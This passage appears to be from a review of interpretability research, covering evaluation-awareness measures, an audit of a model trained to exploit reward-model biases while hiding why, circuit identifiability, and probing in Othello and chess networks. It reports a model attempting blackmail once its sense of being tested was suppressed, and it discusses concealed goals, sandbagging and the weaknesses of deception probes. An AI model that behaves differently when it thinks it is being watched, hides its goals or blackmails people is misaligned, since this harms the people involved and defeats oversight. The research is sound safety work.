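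The Jacobian lens partly supports the autoencoder method's results. Gurnee and colleagues scored activations by how highly the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" compared with unrelated words. When they compared positions at the start of Opus 4.6's turns, one that the autoencoder method had flagged scored higher than one it had not flagged 85% of the time. The two methods are quite different and agree reasonably well, but both could be responding to a text that looks like a test.

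An intervention is more informative. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens directions for about 30 words, such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", from Sonnet 4.5. The share of transcripts containing a statement that the model was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. This is what we would expect if the model had avoided blackmail partly because it represented the scenario as a test. But the comparison was with the unmodified model, so it would help to know the effect of removing the directions for 30 unrelated words. Even after the intervention, the model did not attempt blackmail in 93% of the runs.

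The evidence supports using these measures to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend for theirs. It doesn't show that on a particular occasion the model believed it was being tested, or that a rate of 20% means it was 20% confident.

### An audit of a hidden goal

For a firmer test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the model that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, whose hidden goal is to exploit the biases of its reward model. It learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study that lists 52 of them. Further training taught it to act on 47 and conceal the reason. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes because it has learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The concept that connects these habits is higher-order, since a chocolate recipe and a strange piece of code have no wording in common.

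An AI agent had to investigate the model and explain its behaviour. It succeeded if it showed that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

One of those other tools was a sparse autoencoder trained on the same kind of generic text. It had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. An agent could therefore find several of the biases and miss what they had in common. Earlier work had found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, so the feature was missing because of the autoencoder's training data as well as the method.

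The comparison has a weakness because the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation and had already learned about the Oxford study. When it wrote about "known reward model biases", it may have drawn partly on what it had learned and not only on the activation. Giving it activations from the model before the special training would help show how much the verbalizer adds.

The Jacobian lens has no such memory, because it is a fixed table of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to this model and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 tokens for all three kinds of prompt they tried, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never found these words in the top 25 for a comparison model without the hidden goal. So the activations probably contain information about the goal, although the researchers knew which two words to look for.

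The choice of layer mattered too. The output of an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

### Readers that answer questions

Some researchers train a model to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", which seems more convenient than waiting for an explanation to mention the subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models from their verbalizers and found that simply rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by as much as 10%. For example, when the activation came from a model that might be deliberately underperforming, asking "Why did the assistant answer with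 this?" gave different results from asking "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?"

The second question suggests an answer, so a reader can make a plausible guess from it even after finding nothing relevant in the activation. One reader, given an activation from an exchange about bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation of why a brand name was easy to remember. An explanation that mentions ethical concern is better evidence when no question suggested that concern. The researchers trained the readers on one narrow set of questions and expect that a broader set would make them more reliable.

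## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

A natural language autoencoder can get the same reward for two contradictory descriptions of an activation. Claims about circuits, features and algorithms have the same problem when more than one account of a model passes the test. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with the assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. If all we know about two numbers is that they add up to 10, neither is identifiable. Measuring the total more precisely won't help, but measuring their difference would let us work out both numbers.

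*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. An explanation of a given behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given test.

### Counting explanations of XOR

XOR is a logical operation that takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to build it from simpler operations, including these two:

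| a, b | a or b | a and b | First but not second | a but not b | b but not a | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The answers in bold always agree, so only the intermediate steps could reveal which method a network uses.

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network and checking whether the circuit still gave the right answers. They found 85 circuits that passed. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation, requiring every label to fit the labels of the neurons feeding into it. On average, a circuit had 535.8 acceptable sets of labels.

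So many incompatible explanations can pass the same tests because a neuron's activation is a continuous number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as "on". Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a and b, and its activation is 0 when both are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are 1. The neuron computes "a or b" if the threshold is 0.5, but "a and b" if it is 1.5.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for its steps in the network. They tried two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both passed a strict test based on interventions, and the researchers found a total of 159 ways to place them in the network.

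Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off at about four operations.

These totals overstate the disagreement, since two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. But the two formulas do describe different steps. It is unclear how these results carry over to language models, which are far larger than these networks but also use each neuron for far more tasks. Greater size alone doesn't seem to prevent the problem, since Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits that fitted just the last few layers of a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s.

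Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one candidate either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does an equally simple circuit containing only B. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas the B-only circuit would output 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way. The backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit suggest that real models contain this kind of redundancy, and in real models nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

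One response is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation might only need to predict and control a network's behaviour. That is reasonable when the rival explanations agree everywhere, but less reassuring when they agree on the researcher's test prompts and might disagree once people use the model for something else.

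### Finding concepts in random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of regions tested. An untrained language model, whose parameters are random, can serve as a similar control, since it has not learned any concepts.

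Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised parameters. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per autoencoder, then used the label to judge whether the tokens that activated the feature had been marked correctly. In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as those for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores did separate a trained one-layer model from a random one.

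A control experiment suggests why. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell nearly to chance. In the other random models, a token has the same embedding each time, so the activations still carry information about which token came in. A feature could therefore be correctly labelled "the word 'lie'" even in a network that has learned nothing, because the label would describe the text rather than anything the network does with it.

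Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few. The usual score doesn't measure this difference, even though it is the one that matters most for abstract concepts.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every such finding as a statistical estimate, report how much it varies, and test it against explicit alternatives. The simplest alternative is that a random network would have done as well. A researcher applies the same method to B randomised networks, counts the number k that score at least as high as the trained one, and computes

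p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and about 0.08 if seven do. Only the first result would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. (Random labels, the control for probes, keep the network and scramble the answers. This test does the reverse.)

The paper applied the test to probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of it comes directly from the word's identity.

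A third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents where places are. The embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the embeddings passed through random layers, this figure fell to about 38%. When they passed through the trained layers, it rose slightly instead, and by the end the difference from the random network was clear. So the model's layers had learned something about geography, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have credited them with information that was already in the embeddings.

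Failing this test doesn't show that a concept is absent. The sentiment experiment used only 1,000 sentences, and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a larger study might have found a difference. Passing the test doesn't show much either, as the paper acknowledges. A probe meant to detect deception might easily beat its random counterparts when it is really detecting instructions to play a character. Researchers can make the comparison more demanding, for example by randomising only some of the layers or using a partly trained version of the model.

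The paper argues that better methods are not an alternative to more statistics, because many of the improvements so far, such as limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses. Testing against random networks also takes little compute, since 20 of them are enough to get p below 0.05 and none needs training.

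### Matching an algorithm to a network

A wrong explanation should be less likely to pass a test based on interventions than one based on labels or probes. Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to state what interventions can establish. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing an activation has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

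A simple algorithm can complete indirect-object prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It has one variable, which records whether the giver's name came first or second, and it outputs the other name. Here the giver came second, so the answer is "Mary". A researcher runs the model on another prompt, in which the giver came first, and copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds this variable into the original run. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "John". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

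The variable may not sit in particular neurons, so researchers first rewrite the activation with a reversible function φ, called an alignment map. If h is the activation for the original prompt and g the one for the other prompt, the new activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(g)))

where "swap" replaces a few chosen entries of φ(h) with those of φ(g). Usually φ is linear, in effect a rotation, and a training process finds the one that gives the highest accuracy. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

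Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. Their main other assumptions are that the activations at every layer still distinguish every input, and that for any given output, each layer has some possible activation that would produce it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. Such a match provides no information about how the network normally works.

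The researchers also trained such maps on networks that can't perform the task. Using a small reversible neural network as φ, they reached 100% accuracy on the two-name task in Pythia models with random parameters. A random model has no method for choosing between Mary and John, so the method must have come from the map.

Flexible maps can also hide real differences between layers. In a small network that compared two pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm's steps much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while flexible maps matched them almost equally well in every layer. In practice, though, flexible maps failed to match one algorithm, which copied the first input. Accuracy stayed at around 50%, apparently because the map was too small.

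### What justifies a simpler map?

Restricting φ to linear functions makes the test much more informative. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfectly accurate at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own.

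This pattern makes linear maps look trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so even they may add something that isn't in the model. Assuming the linear representation hypothesis would justify using only linear maps, but then a successful match couldn't count as independent evidence for the hypothesis. Linear maps, like linear probes, may also miss concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.

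The way transformers work partly justifies starting with linear maps. Attention heads and neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums, so a linear map can detect information in a form that a single later component could pick out. But several layers working together can use information in more complicated forms, so linear maps may not be enough.

Testing the map on new material may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their flexible map had low accuracy. It had evidently learned particular names rather than the order of givers and receivers. This check requires no assumption about how networks encode information, but its strength depends on how much the new text differs from the training text. A map that handles new names might still fail on a new kind of sentence.

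### A patch through a dormant pathway

Even a linear intervention on a single direction can succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three hidden units and outputs whatever number it receives. Its output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 1 has no connection to the output, and unit 2 is always 0 in normal use.

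| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along units 1 and 2 jointly | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last row patches a direction that gives units 1 and 2 equal weight. The two inputs differ by 4 on unit 1 and not at all on unit 2, and patching along the shared direction adds 2 to each unit. This activates unit 2, which changes the output to 5, just as it would change if the researcher had found where the network stores its input. But the network stores its input in unit 3, which the patch left alone.

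Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction representing the position of the repeated name, first in the hidden units of a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and then in the residual stream. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect the rest of the model. The figures below show the average reduction in the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

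| What they patched | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, where a "disconnected" part of the direction is one that the name mover heads can't read, all three patches work. In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly helps the model give the right answer. The researchers also found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so success didn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

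Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see the effects it describes as facts about how networks spread information across units. They argue that unit 3 of the toy network would also fail the proposed test, which removes the disconnected part of a direction. Unit 3 can be split into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along the connected part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, rather than 5.

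That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and rescaling the part to that length brings the output back to 5. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without it. Either way, the test doesn't single out the illusory direction in the toy network, so the reply's main point still holds. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in that network, because rotating the hidden units makes the two directions swap roles. They argue that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix different components.

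Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a fall of about 50% in the model's preference can mean very little if its probability for the right name only drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a patch to one layer that consistently halves a strong preference matters, even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

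The reply's criticism is stronger for another experiment, which concerned facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the training may only have found a direction that produces one particular answer.

The two groups agree on more than the exchange suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name position, they also found it in the residual stream (70% accuracy) and hardly at all in the feed-forward layer (4%). Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also a co-author of the 2024 published version of the original paper, which Sutter and colleagues cite. Whatever one calls the effect, an experimenter who had patched only the learned direction and measured only the model's preference could easily have been wrong about where the information was. Patching the whole layer as well takes little extra work and can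 reveal the problem.

### Why rival explanations of deception are harder to rule out

For grammatical number, a researcher can often state a rival explanation and find a sentence that could rule it out. For example, a model might match its verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", such a model would produce "do", whereas one that matches the subject would produce "does". If the model produces the right form here and in similar sentences, the researcher can rule out the nearest-noun explanation.

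Researchers have fewer such checks for deception. When a flexible map failed on new names, the failure was easy to detect because the right name is obvious in every prompt. To test a deception map on new kinds of lies, researchers need to know which of the new answers are lies. Comparisons with random networks help rule out only crude alternative explanations, such as the map responding to single words, and not those that involve something the model has learned, such as role-play.

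Some rival explanations of deception also predict the same answers in every case. Suppose a model always agrees with the user about whether the Moon landing was staged. It may retrieve the facts, register that the user is wrong and repeat the user's opinion anyway, or it may repeat the opinion without retrieving the facts. Only the first is a lie, but both explanations predict the same answer for every combination of fact and opinion, so asking more questions of this kind won't show which is correct.

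Swapping the represented fact wouldn't help either, because the answer follows the user's opinion in both cases. A successful truth probe also wouldn't help, since a model can carry information it doesn't use. A researcher would have to find another behaviour that depends on the model comparing the fact with the opinion, such as steering the user away from evidence, and would need a reason to expect a lying model to do this.

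## Why are conclusions firmer in board games?

In a board game, the position and the rules determine whether a square holds a white disc or a rook can take a queen. Nobody has a comparable way to list which of a language model's answers are lies. Researchers have used probes, patching and learned features on game-playing networks too, so they can see how well these methods work when the right answers are available.

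Games also let researchers test whether the variety of language causes the difficulty. A list of moves has no synonyms, irony or genres, so if varied wording were the only cause, the difficulty should disappear in games.

### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. They gave the model each game as a list of squares, such as E3 or D6, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that open with C5, made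 illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The labels were certain because a program can compute them by replaying the moves. At the best layer, a linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong and a small neural network got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of the model, both kinds of probe got about 26% or more wrong. They concluded that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form.

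The labels turned out to be the problem. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, proposed that the model records whose disc is on a square, not what colour it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then

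colour = m × t

with 1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of m and t gives this product, so a linear probe for "black" fails even if the model stores m perfectly. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6%.

This is a mild case of the mismatch between human and machine categories that Hewitt and colleagues warn about. It was easy to fix because a program could label every square under either scheme. A deception probe might fail for an equally simple reason, but researchers would have to relabel every example by hand to test a new definition.

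The rules also determine what an intervention should do. Li and colleagues edited the activations so that one disc appeared to have changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues did about as well with a simpler edit, adding a direction to the activations.

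Even in Othello, a model may not use what a probe can read. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer model predicted legal moves about 95% of the time and that probes could read the board from it, but editing the board represented inside it did not affect its moves. In the larger model, Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the model often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Editing its internal board still changed its moves, so the larger model probably has more than one way of finding them.

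### Chess concepts as functions

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, define a concept as a function that takes a chess position and returns a number. "Has both bishops", for example, returns 1 or 0. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a handwritten formula for evaluating positions, and wrote another 116 themselves. They trained linear probes for these concepts at every layer of AlphaZero and at many stages of its training, which used only games against itself.

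This showed when and where each concept became readable. Many started to become easier to read around step 32,000 of the million training steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. By step 64,000, a probe at the tenth of 20 layers explained more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate improved from layer to layer, while those for threats in general peaked in the early layers and then got worse, perhaps because the network had already used that information. A second training run gave similar results. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are only correlations, so a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept.

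Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) added interventions in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, without the search program that normally accompanies it. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that have a single best line of play and that the network solves. They then looked for signs that the network represents the third move of that line (counting both players' moves) when choosing the first.

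Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55. A probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a random network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly with the position.

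This is good evidence of look-ahead, and it depends on the puzzle database. The database lists the best line, so the researchers knew which square should matter before they patched anything.

### Checking feature labels with rules

The most direct comparison with language models comes from a study of learned features. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders and a similar tool that breaks attention into features on a newer Leela network. The network is strong even without search, solving 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

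The researchers first guessed what a feature represents from the squares where it was most active. They then wrote the guess as a rule and had a program test it on other positions. Precision and recall are calculated over squares here, not over sentences as in the promise example.

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
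| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Square where own queen or rook gives checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square where opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square of the same colour as own king's | 100% | 8.6% |

The simplest label is perfect, but the tactical ones are much less accurate. The rule for the fourth row is also looser than its label, since it tests whether the queen or rook gives check, not checkmate. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to the splitting of broad concepts into narrower features. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean the label is too broad, and the rule doesn't identify the narrower concept.

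Still, the test exposes errors that a list of top examples would hide. A feature that activates on only 10% of positions with a mate threat could look convincing in such a list. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) named features for tactics such as pins by looking at the positions that activated them most, and they call their results preliminary.

Three chess players, two rated above 2000 and one above 1000, also scored the activations from 1 to 5 for consistency. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. The low score for neurons contrasts with Cammarata's findings in language models, although he counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The players' scores and the rules measure different things, because a feature can be consistent and still have the wrong label.

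Lin and colleagues also examined a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a different capture. They tried two changes:

| | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| Original position | 28.8% |
| White's pawn on g2 removed from the board | 91.7% |
| Pawn left in place, "own pawn" feature on g2 switched off | 90.6% |

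The close match is strong evidence that the feature represents the concept in its label. To run the same test on a deception feature, a researcher would have to remove the deceit from a conversation without changing anything else.

The explanation for the network's hesitation is weaker. Lin and colleagues think the network gives too much weight to defense. They suggest that the g2 pawn, by protecting the queen, makes the network less likely to move the queen. Switching off the pawn feature weakened a "queen exchange" feature that tends to track whether the queen is protected. But steering against that feature directly raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, so most of the pawn feature's effect must come from elsewhere.

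### Why there is no rule for sarcasm or deceit

A rule of this kind always gives the same answer for the same input. That works for "White can capture the queen", because the position determines whether it is true. But "Great, another meeting" can be sarcastic from one colleague and sincere from another. If 60 of 100 uses are sarcastic, a rule based only on the sentence will be wrong at least 40 times.

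A rule could use the whole conversation, which would often help with sarcasm because sarcastic people usually want others to notice. Someone would still have to list every possible clue, from exaggerated praise to a complaint two messages earlier. Deceit is harder because liars try not to leave clues, so the host's whole conversation with the guest may be the same whether the host is lying or mistaken.

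Chess has concepts like this too. A player who leaves a bishop undefended may have set a trap or made an oversight, and the position and the move are the same in both cases. A program can easily check whether the opponent can take the bishop, and an engine can calculate whether taking it would be a mistake. Neither result shows whether the player intended a trap, since a careless move can happen to set a good one. Chess doesn't involve language, so the variety of language can't explain why this concept is hard to detect.

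### Disputes that remain in games

Many strategic concepts in chess also have no agreed definition. McGrath and colleagues' "threats" score combines which pieces are under attack with Stockfish's estimate of how much each threat matters. If a probe predicts this score poorly, that could mean that AlphaZero doesn't compute the threats or that it weights them differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues accept that the score is a partly arbitrary ground truth, because other engines and other versions of Stockfish would give different scores. AlphaZero may also use concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games.

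Exact concepts can also be hard to separate. If a queen shields its king from an attacking rook, a researcher can't move the queen to safety without exposing the king to check. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studies an easier case, the fork, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Moving the king to a nearby safe square leaves only the attack on the queen.

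An exact definition doesn't guarantee that a network computes a concept in one place. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human chess players and takes a skill rating as an input. Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved the average depth of the attention heads that influence a knight fork by 0.88 layers, with the network's parameters unchanged.

Researchers can also identify an algorithm correctly and still fail to predict what the network does. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Jenner and colleagues' network favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solved, and patching showed the same pattern as before.

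Sandmann and colleagues argue that a preference for safe play in the late layers overrides the solution. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of these puzzles. However, on a separate set of puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than stop the network from discarding a good move. "Safety" here means a few terms from Stockfish's formula, which they describe as proxies. The label may be too specific, as "desperate" may be for the emotion vector that increased blackmail.

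### Does the Othello model have a world model?

The most basic dispute is about the board itself. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on Othello games and then tested what the networks relied on when learning something new. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly trained the networks on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relies on the board should predict the same label for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often predict different labels for different boards.

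After training on Othello, all five kinds of network were worse at telling boards apart than untrained copies. The transformer's score fell from 0.84 to 0.62, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, its drawings often had some discs wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board.

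Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks can predict sequences well without learning the underlying world model. They found the same problem in a transformer that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly. When they trained it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems.

This result and the earlier Othello results can both be true, because the experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues showed that a network uses information about discs to choose legal moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that networks do not rely on the full board when they learn a new task from a few examples. Training a network only to predict legal moves does little to make it track differences between boards that don't affect those moves. Everyone agrees where the discs are, so the remaining disagreement is about what counts as having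 a model of the board.

### How much of the difficulty comes from language?

If the variety of language were the main cause, results should be firm for games and disputed for language. The evidence fits a different division better:

| | The input settles the answer | The answer needs judgement or outside facts |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Othello discs, possible captures: firm | King safety, traps: disputed or untested |
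| Language | Grammatical number: fairly firm | Sarcasm, deceit: disputed |

The availability of correct labels matters more than how much the examples vary. Sentences with plural subjects vary enormously, yet researchers have learned a lot about how models represent number because they can get the correct answers from a grammar book. Similarly, there are far too many Othello games for a model to memorise, but a program can label as many positions as a researcher wants. Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million labelled games for training their probes.

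The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these game networks are much smaller than current language models and each does only one thing, which may partly explain the firmer conclusions. But *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello test on seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy, so the test doesn't require specially built networks.

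Language makes the problem worse when no rule determines whether a concept is present. A person has to judge each new way of deceiving someone, so collections stay small and their examples tend to be similar. A probe can then succeed by detecting a style or a topic instead of deception, and researchers can't generate a million varied counterexamples to check. It is also harder to change one thing at a time in a story than on a chessboard. Better sampling and more careful editing can reduce these problems, but researchers still won't know what a speaker intended.
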